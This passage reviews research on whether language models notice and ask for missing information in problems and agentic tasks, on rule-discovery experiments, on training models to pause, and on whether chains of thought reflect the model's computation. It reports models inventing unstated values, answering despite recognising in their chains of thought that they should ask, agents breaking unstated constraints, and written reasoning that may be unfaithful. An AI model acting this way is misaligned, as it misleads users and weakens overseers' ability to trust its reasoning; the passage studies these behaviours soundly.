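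Huang, Zhang and colleagues applied this measure to the game Twenty Questions, dividing each question's expected gain by the uncertainty that remained. On a set of common animals, places, foods and objects, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both asked questions that removed about 20 per cent of the remaining uncertainty on average. Yet GPT-5 identified 54 per cent of the targets and GPT-5-mini 42 per cent. When the researchers gave several models the same finished dialogue, the stronger ones were also better at working out the target, so using the answers is a separate skill from asking informative questions.

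Most models reduced uncertainty quickly at first, then slowed down when only similar candidates remained. The fast start is weak evidence of reasoning, because "Is it alive?" is a standard opening in a familiar game. The models had more trouble near the end, where the best question depends on the particular answers so far and is harder to copy from an earlier game.

### Solving a problem and finding the question

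Most of the problems in QuestBench have k = 1, meaning that the answer to one question is enough to solve them. The model has to choose such a question from a list. Some problems come from school mathematics, with one necessary fact removed. Others are Blocksworld problems that only partly describe the starting position, and the answer to the right question determines which plan is shortest. Some of the Blocksworld problems need no question, and the list includes the option of not asking one.

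The logic problems are about an imaginary person called Alice. In a small example, the solver is told that Alice is smart and has to work out whether she is pleasant. There are three rules: if she is smart, she is jittery; if she is jittery and worried, she is pleasant; and if she is pleasant, she is worried. The solver can work out that she is jittery. If she is also worried, she must be pleasant, and if she isn't worried, she can't be pleasant. So the solver should ask whether she is worried. QuestBench's logic problems are much larger than this, with an average of 38 variables. Its planning problems average 46, and its school mathematics problems average fewer than four.

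These are some of the scores without worked examples, along with those of a simple search program:

| System | Logic | Planning | School mathematics, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% |
| Search program, up to ten steps deep | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% |

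The search program finds the missing fact by following the rules systematically, so it is as much a problem for this argument as the planner LAMA was for the argument about subgoals.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because the problems were too hard. They put the missing fact back and kept only the problems for which a model could solve at least one completed version. GPT-4o could do this for all 1,150 logic problems, but its score for choosing the right question was still 27.4 per cent. This filter is lenient for logic problems because the answer is either true or false and there are often several completed versions, so a system that guessed would usually get one right. The planning problems are harder to guess. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved a completed version of 4,273 of them, but chose the right question for only 54 per cent of those.

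A later comparison by Huang, Zhang and colleagues avoids the weakness in the logic test. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly answered 97.6 per cent of their logic problems with k = 3 when given all the facts. When it had to ask for the three missing facts, it gathered enough information only 27.5 per cent of the time.

### Several missing facts

Those logic problems belong to MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems that Huang, Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026. It extends QuestBench to cases where a model needs several facts, and covers mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and Twenty Questions. The researchers made three measurements:

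- whether a model could say how many facts were missing;
- whether it could name a smallest sufficient set before asking anything;
- whether it gathered enough facts when it could ask one question at a time and decide when to answer.

They say a run has "final sufficiency" if the facts the model has gathered through its questions determine the correct answer, whether or not the model then gives it.

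These are results for logic problems with three missing facts:

| Model | Said that three were missing | Gathered enough facts | Answered correctly | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.5% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not reported | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5% | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 |

The models almost never mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one, but they underestimated how much was missing. GPT-5 gave the right number of missing facts for 93.5 per cent of problems that lacked one fact and 50 per cent of those that lacked two. When two facts were missing, the models' estimates were too low more than four times as often as they were too high.

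Naming the facts in advance was harder still. No model named the right set for more than 40 per cent of the problems with two missing facts, or 20 per cent of those with three, and telling the models how many to name helped only a little. This is the least reliable of the three measurements, because nearly all the logic problems have several sets of the smallest size that would settle the answer, and only one is scored as correct. Final sufficiency doesn't have this problem, because any facts that settle the answer count.

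GPT-5 therefore usually couldn't say how many facts it needed, but nearly always got them. In the same way, a doctor may not know at the start how many tests a patient will need, but can tell after each result whether the diagnosis is still open. In 81.5 per cent of these runs, GPT-5 kept asking after it had enough information, so its high score doesn't show that it asked only for the missing facts.

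The mathematics problems provide better evidence of precision. A program generated new systems of equations and gave the models a list of quantities to ask about, including irrelevant ones and ones they could work out for themselves. With four quantities missing, GPT-5-mini always got the information it needed in exactly four questions. If a list had ten quantities, a random choice of four would be right one time in 210. A stock of typical questions wouldn't explain this result, because the equations were new and the main task was to find out what the target depended on. The equations state those connections explicitly, which probably makes them easier to follow than the logic rules, where several routes can lead to the same conclusion.

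A model's skill in one field was a poor guide to its skill in another. In the logic problems with three missing facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information only 38 per cent of the time, far less often than GPT-5. But it did much better than GPT-5 in one kind of gene-regulation problem, where the model has to find out which genes are active at the start to predict the state a network will settle into. With four facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 90.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5 62.8 per cent. If models chose what to ask by using one general procedure for tracking what an answer depends on, we would expect these two to rank in the same order in both fields, unless something else, such as how soon each stops asking, also varied between them.

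Some of the failures occur because the model stops asking questions too soon. Huang, Zhang and colleagues rejected any answer a model gave before it had asked three questions. Qwen3-30B still chose its own questions, but it gathered enough facts in 53.2 per cent of runs, up from 27.5 per cent. GPT-5-mini's results hardly changed. The rejection also signalled to the model that it didn't know enough yet, so the gain may come partly from that hint.

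When a model asked for a needed fact only in its second question, it usually did about as well as when it asked for one in its first. Models also tended to gather more of the facts they needed when they asked questions one at a time than when they asked the same number together, presumably because each answer helped them choose the next question.

### Right answers from too few facts

Most tests of language models record only whether the final answer is correct. MT-InfoSeek shows how misleading that can be. Gemini 3 Flash answered 67.5 per cent of the logic problems with k = 3 correctly, but had enough information for only 40.5 per cent. Each problem appeared twice with the same starting facts, once with "true" as the right answer and once with "false". A system that was right whenever it had enough facts and tossed a coin otherwise would score

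40.5 + (59.5 / 2) ≈ 70 per cent,

which is close to what Gemini 3 Flash scored. In MediQ, an earlier set of multiple-choice medical questions, Qwen3-30B could choose the right answer in 58 to 69 per cent of cases from the incomplete opening information, without asking anything. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that it was fairly good at questioning patients.

The medical problems in MT-InfoSeek also test the order of the questions. In one diagnostic guide, whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models that asked in the guide's order reached the right diagnosis more often, even among runs in which they obtained every necessary fact. The same facts support the same diagnosis in any order, so a wrong order probably caused some of the errors indirectly, or was a sign that the model didn't know the guide. Giving the models the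 guides raised their accuracy considerably, but they still made mistakes.

### Asking without a list

A list of possible questions makes a test easier, because the model only has to recognise a useful question, not think of one. The list also hints that something may be missing. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) provides no such list. Each of its 2,310 mathematical problems lacks exactly one necessary fact, which the model has to request in its own words. Another model, GPT-4o mini, has the fact and provides it only if the request matches it, so a vague request for help fails.

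Without worked examples, GPT-5.1 obtained the missing fact in 80 per cent of the problems and solved 69 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained it more often, in 87 per cent, but solved only 49 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, obtained it in 61 per cent and solved 3 per cent. GPT-4o mini can misjudge a request, which may explain some of the failures to obtain the fact.

Llama often asked for the right fact but could hardly ever use the reply, which is a problem for the argument that asking for the missing fact is evidence of reasoning. The design of the problems may explain this. In some families the same kind of fact is always absent, such as the starting probability in a problem about Bayes' theorem, so a system can learn to ask for it without working out what the particular problem needs. In other families, the missing item could be any one of several resistors or coefficients,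 so the system has to examine the problem to find out which. A correct request is better evidence of reasoning in these families, and better still if the model then solves the problem.

Even an open request leaves out much of the difficulty of ordinary life. In all these mathematical and logical problems, someone has already decided which quantities matter and how they are connected. Nobody has done this for the team going to Lisbon. A planner can ask whether anyone is teaching a workshop the day before the conference only after thinking of that possibility.

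### Noticing a gap without a warning

In MT-InfoSeek's logic problems, the standard instructions tell the model that the initial facts are insufficient and that it must ask questions. The results therefore show how well models look for missing facts when told that some are missing. Removing this reminder made little difference to GPT-5-mini but lowered the final sufficiency of a small Qwen model by 14 percentage points.

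Li and colleagues had already found that models seldom flag missing information. The researchers gave models a mix of complete and incomplete planning problems, with "not sure" as a possible answer. About 42 per cent of the problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o chose "not sure" for 0.7 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4.6 per cent.

Huang, Qin and colleagues tested this more directly with CRITIC-math, a set of mathematical problems from which they had removed either a premise or the question itself. They gave the problems to DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Plus, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With no further instructions, the models asked for information in 19 to 34 per cent of the problems that lacked a premise. When told they could ask if they needed to, they did so in 44 to 56 per cent. They rarely asked when nothing was missing.

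The chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus suggest that the models often noticed more than their answers revealed. In about three-quarters of the cases where they failed to ask for a missing premise, the models addressed the gap in their chains of thought, for example by making an assumption. In roughly a fifth, they recognised there that they needed to ask, but answered anyway. In one case, the model wrote, "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer", then answered ±2 without asking. These proportions are approximate because DeepSeek-R1 classified the chains of thought, including its own.

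If the chains of thought are a fair guide, inserting a typical value isn't a reliable sign of pattern completion, because a system can work out that a fact is missing, fail to get it, and then guess.

In other problems, Huang, Qin and colleagues removed the question and left only a statement, such as "a bicycle is travelling at 20 feet per minute". The models asked for information in 3 to 35 per cent of these problems without further instructions, and in 35 to 58 per cent when told they could. When DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus didn't ask, they nearly always invented a question in their chains of thought and answered it. A missing question is closer to ambiguity than to underspecification, because the solver doesn't know which problem the user has in mind. Failing to ask here is weak evidence of whether a model can track what an answer depends on.

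### Trained habits and reasonable guesses

Training may discourage models from asking. When a program grades only the final answer to a complete problem, the model gets no reward for asking a question. It could therefore learn to always answer, even when it notices that information is missing. Its failure to ask would then reflect performance rather than competence. The large effect of giving models permission to ask supports this explanation, as does the effect of blocking Qwen3-30B's early answers.

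Huang, Qin and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,800 examples, some with complete problems and some with incomplete ones. They trained one version on final responses alone and another on chains of thought as well. On problems adapted from a standard mathematics test, the version trained without chains of thought asked for 78 per cent of the missing premises, compared with 57 per cent for the other. The version trained with chains of thought solved 81 per cent of complete problems, compared with 73 per cent for the version without. The researchers see a conflict between long deliberation and asking, at least as developers currently train models.

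A small amount of training can therefore change how often a model asks, so a low rate of asking is poor evidence that it can't reason. A high rate after such training isn't conclusive either, because the model could have learned a general habit of asking when a problem looks odd. On a harder set, the version without chains of thought also asked for information in about 13 per cent of the problems that were already complete.

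None of these studies tested the models that led ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. QuestBench's scores below 50 per cent come from models from 2024 and early 2025, and CRITIC-math's newest models are from 2025. MIRA-Math includes GPT-5.1, Gemma 4 and Grok 4.20. In MT-InfoSeek, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 only supplied or checked answers to other models' questions. GPT-5's success in gathering facts for the logic problems suggests that newer models would find these problems easy, but it does not suggest that they would ask questions without a reminder or stop asking in time.

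Not asking can also be the better choice. Apart from any limits on the number of questions, all four studies ignore the effort a real user spends answering them. Suppose the trip planner is 90 per cent sure that the team wants three nights in Lisbon, and that answering a question is about €5 worth of trouble for the user. If the hotel is non-refundable and a wrong booking would waste €600, guessing has an expected cost of €60, so the planner should ask. If the hotel allows free cancellation and a mistake would cause only €20 worth of trouble, the expected cost is €2, so the planner should book three nights and tell the user what it has assumed. CRITIC-math would count that as a failure to ask, although the planner has recognised which fact it lacks.

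## Asking and experimenting in the course of a task

An agent that lacks a fact has more options than a model answering a word problem. It can ask the user, look the fact up, try something and see what happens, or guess and carry on. Asking may delay the work for hours if the user is in a meeting. Some missing facts do no harm, because the agent can find them in a file or because the result would be the same whatever they were. An answer that would have settled everything at the start may be of little use after the agent has, for example, bought plane tickets.

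### The value of information

Decision theorists compare these options by the value of information, which is the improvement someone can expect from learning a fact before choosing what to do. If x is the unknown fact, a is an action and U(a, x) is the worth of the result, then

V = E[maxₐ U(a, x)] − maxₐ E[U(a, x)].

E[maxₐ U(a, x)] is the average result for an agent that learns x and then picks the best action. maxₐ E[U(a, x)] is the best average result it can get without knowing x. Asking is worthwhile if V, the difference between the two, is greater than the loss from asking, as it was for the non-refundable hotel.

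*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard for the idea of putting a value on information, and describes an agent that has to write a quarterly report without knowing whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters. Suppose calendar quarters are 60 per cent likely, the right report is worth €100, and the wrong one €20 because the user can reuse parts of it. An agent that guesses "calendar" can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = €68. An agent that knows will get €100, so the information is worth €32. If answering a question is €5 worth of trouble for the user, the agent should ask. If last quarter's report is in a shared folder, the agent should look there instead.

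The agent may also not know whether the user prefers blue or green charts. If the two are equally likely and the wrong colour costs €1, knowing the answer would save 50 cents on average, so the agent should pick one without asking. But the agent is slightly more uncertain about the colour (1 bit) than about the quarters (0.97 bits), so a system that always asked about whatever it was most unsure of would wrongly ask about the colour rather than the quarters.

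### Removing facts from long tasks

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from each of a set of complete tasks to find out when agents ask for missing information. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real programs. The deleted information could be a goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a budget), an input (which file to use) or context (such as which team "the team" is).

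Pu and colleagues then ran agents on each altered task to see whether the gap mattered. They called a gap outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. This produced 285 altered tasks. The agents could question a simulated user, another language model that had the deleted facts and answered only questions about them.

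These are results for four of the five models on MCP-Atlas. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Complete request | Gap, no asking | Gap, asking allowed | Runs with a question | Points gained per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 17 |
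| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 15 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. It asked in nearly every run, including runs where the gap was benign, so a habit of asking could account for much of its gain.

The models did adjust to circumstances. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was sitting beside it and it shouldn't guess, and in others that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked the first user 266 questions and the second 124. The model was partly just following instructions. But nobody told it which gaps were benign, and it asked about those least often. It asked the executive 0.22 questions per run when the gap was benign, compared with 0.99 for the user sitting beside it when the gap was critical.

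Agents often made confident wrong assumptions when a request used a vague phrase such as "the file", but sometimes noticed the missing detail more easily when the request left it out altogether. A system that worked out what the task depended on should notice the problem equally well in both cases, since neither request identifies the file.

All the models used the same harness within each benchmark, so differences on MCP-Atlas come from the models, at least in that harness. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79 per cent of its runs on TheAgentCompany and only 11 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks and the harness both changed between these benchmarks, so we can't tell from these figures which made it ask less often.

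### When a late answer still helps

Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer to fall as an agent commits itself. They wrote this as

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is roughly how much of the work by time t depends on the missing fact and can't be undone. If 30 per cent of the quarterly report is in that position, the €32 answer is worth at most €22.40.

To measure the effect, they took 84 of the altered tasks and supplied the missing fact partway through, in a message that read like a user's afterthought. They disabled the tool for asking, so the timing didn't depend on whether the model noticed the gap. The percentages along the top of this table are shares of the number of actions that a fully informed agent needed:

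| Missing fact | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30 per cent of the way through the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal or input at 90 per cent still did better than those that never learned it, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. A programmer can often rewrite a function late in the job, while the short MCP-Atlas tasks leave little room to start again. Each row is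 based on only 18 to 28 model-task pairs, which may be why some agents did better when told at 10 per cent than at the start.

In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Halfway through is a reasonable time to ask about an input the agent has failed to find, but it is late to ask what the task is. Claude succeeded in 11 per cent of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 per cent, so asking more often did not guarantee success.

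### The model or the harness?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, separated models from harnesses by testing every combination of five models and four harnesses. They adapted 48 tasks and wrote seven versions of each: a complete one, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. With three runs of each version, this came to 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. They checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the rules of the complete version:

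| What the request lacked | Finished | Kept the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The result of zero for missing constraints is weak evidence about reasoning, because a careful person might also open a file if nobody said it was off limits. The versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test, because the agent could see that a restriction existed. Agents kept the rules in 46.6 per cent of those runs.

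Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so some tasks went unfinished because an agent sensibly stopped to ask. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing. The estimate assumes that the reply would have supplied everything the agent lacked.

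Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. Rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mostly because of NullClaw. A model that seldom asks in one harness may ask much more in another. Changing the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw also raised the average success of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. The request rates don't measure whether the agents asked for the right fact, which bears most on whether they were reasoning.

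### Finding a rule by experiment

Sometimes there is nobody to ask, and the only way to get a fact is to run a test. The psychologist Peter Wason, who also devised the card task, studied this in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many people thought it was something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both rules, so testing it can't distinguish them and has no value in the terms used above. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits Wason's rule but not theirs.

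*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one, although 21 found it eventually. The 6 who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Whether it is a mistake to test examples that fit one's guess depends on how the guess relates to the rule. Klayman and Ha showed this in a 1987 analysis, which *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) describes. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "even numbers going up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets the answer "no", which refutes it. A person has to test an example that doesn't fit the guess only when the guess is narrower than the rule, as in Wason's experiment.

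*Numberwang* (eggsyntax and ncase, January 2025) gave language models a harder version. Each of 11 models had to discover ten rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". For each rule, the model started with three examples and could test five lists in each of up to 19 rounds. The models found 11 per cent of the rules on average. Four models found none, o1-preview found three, and the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found four.

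The models often didn't try to refute their guesses, even though they were instructed to in the prompt. Some added exceptions to a refuted hypothesis instead of dropping it. When the rule was that the length of the list must be a prime number, o1-preview tested some lists with one number and some with two, and concluded that any list of at least two numbers would do. A list of four numbers would have refuted this. About a quarter of the attempts failed because the model's output didn't follow the required format. With one attempt per rule and only ten rules, *Numberwang* gives a rough measurement at best.

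Later models do much better at similar games, though the rules differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 models 80 games with number triples. Without special instructions, success ranged from 6 per cent for a small Qwen model to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Letting the Qwen models write a chain of thought raised their success but didn't make them test against their guesses more often. Instructions borrowed from psychology did increase such tests. One was to construct a triple opposite in some respect to the last one. With such instructions, the average success of the six reasoning models rose from 42 to 56 per cent.

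Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words, because models have probably read about Wason's experiment. A player given a bat, a seabird and a small primate, for example, may guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals", and should then test that guess by trying some insects. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2, found 75 per cent of the rules. The more a model proposed examples that fit its own guess, the worse it tended to do (a correlation of −0.78).

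Knowing when to stop testing is a separate difficulty. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science* used a card game in which the player tries to find a rule and can either keep experimenting or commit to a guess. All 12 models tested were overconfident, and a model's caution or boldness affected its score almost as much as its ability to find the rule.

The strongest recent result comes from *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of them, and a small Qwen model beat one. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, though perhaps no single person could beat them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only one of the rerun games when it was given the rules in words, so its main difficulty had been finding the rules rather than using them. Unlike on ARC-AGI-3, an agentic harness didn't help either of the two models tested with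 and without one.

These games are better evidence of reasoning than a request for a missing date, because whether a test is informative depends on the player's guesses so far. To follow even familiar advice like "try the opposite", a model must work out which features of its guess to vary.

### Teaching models to pause

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a reinforcement learning method called GRIL to train models to notice missing information. They deleted one sentence containing a number from each of a set of school mathematics problems, then mixed these with an equal number of complete problems. On an incomplete problem, the model earns a reward for saying that information is missing, and the reward halves with each turn it takes before saying so. The software then supplies the deleted sentence, and the model earns a further reward for solving the problem. The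 model loses points if it says that information is missing from a complete problem.

Before training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters recognised 4.6 per cent of the incomplete problems and went on to solve 1.8 per cent. Telling it that information might be missing raised recognition to 45.7 per cent, so it had failed partly because it had not been prompted to object. After training, it recognised 90.8 per cent and solved 61.6 per cent. On a mixed set, about 96 per cent of its objections were justified, so it was not simply objecting to everything.

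However, the model could object just by writing "insufficient information" in its answer. The software supplied the right sentence whether or not the model had said which fact it needed. Qiu and colleagues therefore showed that training can teach a small model to detect that a fact is missing, but not that the model could identify which one.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a wider range of responses. A model that lacks a fact it needs can ask for it, give an answer that depends on it ("if the room is w metres wide, you need …"), or decline to answer. The paper's Missing-Premise Benchmark has 274 problems and awards 100 points for asking, 75 for a conditional answer, 50 for declining, 25 for stating an assumption and 0 for inventing a value without saying so.

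Qwen3-8B averaged 22.8 points before reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded only correct answers to complete problems lowered its average to 8.7, which supports the suspicion that ordinary training discourages models from asking questions. Training on incomplete problems with graded rewards raised it to 51.7. GPT-5 scored 20.1 without such training.

The trained model's score of 51.7 is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that always declined to answer would score 50. The model did not always decline, since it still solved 91.5 per cent of the ordinary GSM8K problems. But a version trained simply to say "I don't know" scored 48.7, and Tong and colleagues trained and graded their model on the same scale, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

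Training can also make questions more useful. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied incomplete bug reports and found that missing error messages seemed to do the most harm. They also found that users couldn't answer many questions, such as those about a program's internal state. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about facts that mattered and that users could supply. A coding agent given the answers to this model's questions fixed as many bugs as one given the answers to GPT-5's questions, although the model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

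### If asking is a trained habit

A critic can say that such training removes whatever evidence asking once provided. A model that is rewarded for objecting to incomplete problems will object to them out of routine. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. Someone could fill in most fault reports quite well by always asking for the error message, the steps that produce the fault and the expected behaviour, without understanding any particular program.

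But training a model to ask questions doesn't by itself show that it isn't reasoning when it asks them. Medical schools teach students to ask about allergies and mark them down if they forget. A doctor taught this way may still understand why the question matters, and may think to ask about a patient's pet parrot when no checklist mentions it. Passing a test is weaker evidence of reasoning once developers have trained the model for it, but training a pattern completer to handle one kind of missing information needn't help it with another.

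How readily a model asks questions can depend on its training, its permissions, its harness and how busy the user is, so it is often weak evidence of what the model could work out. Choosing the right fact to ask about or test in an unfamiliar case is harder to explain as a habit.

Transfer is therefore the most informative thing to test. Developers could train a model only on problems with a deleted number, then give it a problem that includes every number but relies on a definition that doesn't cover the case. One of Tong and colleagues' examples defines [n], the sum of the factors of n, only for n below 10, but the problem is to find [11]. A model that had learned to look for missing numbers would calculate an answer, while one that tracked what the answer depends on should respond that the definition doesn't cover 11. The test would also need some complete problems that look odd.

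The improvement in Qiu and colleagues' models carried over to questions in new subjects, including general knowledge and common sense, but the gaps in those questions were also made by deleting a premise. Tong and colleagues' models improved on two outside sets of unanswerable mathematics problems, but those sets may contain gaps similar to the broad range the models had trained on.

Jhaveri and colleagues report transfer to tasks less like the training task. They trained models on examples of good testing in the number game, so that the models would try to disprove their guesses without special instructions. The models then did better at a task from developmental psychology, in which the player must find out which objects switch on a machine, and at correcting their own wrong answers in mathematics. These gains are hard to explain as a habit tied to number triples. But the study concerns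 testing a guess rather than noticing a missing fact, and a model could apply a general rule such as "look for a counterexample" without understanding when it helps.

None of these experiments trained a model on one kind of gap and tested it on a clearly different kind while requiring it to name the missing fact. Researchers could, for example, train the trip planner to ask about dates and budgets, then test it on a request that includes both. While working, it would find on the conference website that speakers must register in person the day before. The request would look complete, but the planner should ask whether any of the five travellers is speaking.

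## The written chain of thought and the computation inside the model

A system's behaviour often doesn't show whether the system worked out an answer or produced it in some other way. Block thought that the processing behind the behaviour settles the question. Researchers can look for a language model's processing in its chain of thought, if the developer reveals it, and in the activity inside the network, if they have its parameters.

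Suppose the trip planner writes, "The conference opens on Monday morning, so the team must arrive by Sunday night", and then books Sunday flights. It is tempting to think that we have watched it reason. That impression depends on several claims about the chain of thought, which may not all be true:

- it is useful, meaning that the model gives better answers when it writes one;
- it causes the answer through what it says, so that different words would have led to a different booking;
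- it is truthful, meaning that it reports the computation that produced the answer.

Mitchell drew similar distinctions when she spoke to Quanta Magazine. She accepts that chains of thought improve answers but says the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed. The planner might have selected Sunday before it generated any text. Or the sentence about Monday might have contributed to the booking but left out another influence, such as a Sunday flight at the top of the search results.

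### Why writing more helps

Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which passes text through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Within each layer, the network processes all the tokens in parallel, and a mechanism called attention lets it use information from earlier tokens when processing each one. A longer input gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. A single pass can therefore perform many operations in parallel, but only a limited number in series, where each operation needs the result of the one before.

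To find a ball hidden under one of five cups after a long list of swaps between the cups, a person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that has to name the final cup immediately must combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. If it can write first, it can record the ball's position after every swap, so each pass through the network handles only one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing. The gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with n, the length of the input:

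| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a tiny memory, proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem like the cups, where the solver tracks a fixed number of possible states, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps up to a fixed power of n |

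Part of their general result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing t(n) tokens. The left half says that whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in about t(n) steps, some transformer can do by writing that many tokens. To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that uses each token to record one step of the machine, and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current position. The right half says that transformers cannot solve anything that needs much more memory than the length of the chain.

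The construction uses an idealised form of attention. It shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't show that training will find them. The claim that a transformer needs the chain for problems like the cups also rests on a conjecture in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. Because that claim concerns inputs of every length, we can't use it to work out how many swaps a particular model could follow without writing anything.

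Trained networks behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports tests on three tasks that computer scientists believe have no parallel shortcut. Without a chain of thought, transformers either needed very many layers or failed. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain in the same limited class, and researchers have since calculated the minimum chain length for various problems.

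On a serial problem, the tokens in a chain of thought have to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, though not necessarily in English or any other form that a reader would recognise. This is a good explanation of why chains of thought are useful, and it doesn't assume that they contain reasoning in any richer sense.

### Dots and wrong steps

The clearest example of useful text that has no meaning comes from a 2024 New York University experiment in which strings of dots replaced a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, who worked on both the experiment and the theory above, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

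The theory also suggests that dots can add parallel work but not serial work. A row of dots gives the network more positions at which to compute, but each dot is the same whatever the network has just worked out, so it carries no result into the next pass. If that is right, dots could help a model compare many pairs of numbers at once, but they couldn't replace the record of where the ball is. This may also be part of why dots didn't help the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, although those models had no training in using them.

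In 2025, Kambhampati's group tested whether the written steps need to be correct. They trained models on a formal reasoning task with wrong or irrelevant chains in place of the correct ones, and the models did no worse. Millière and Buckner report that models trained on invalid or nonsensical chains can even do better than models trained on valid ones. A model trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote an invalid chain followed by a correct solution.

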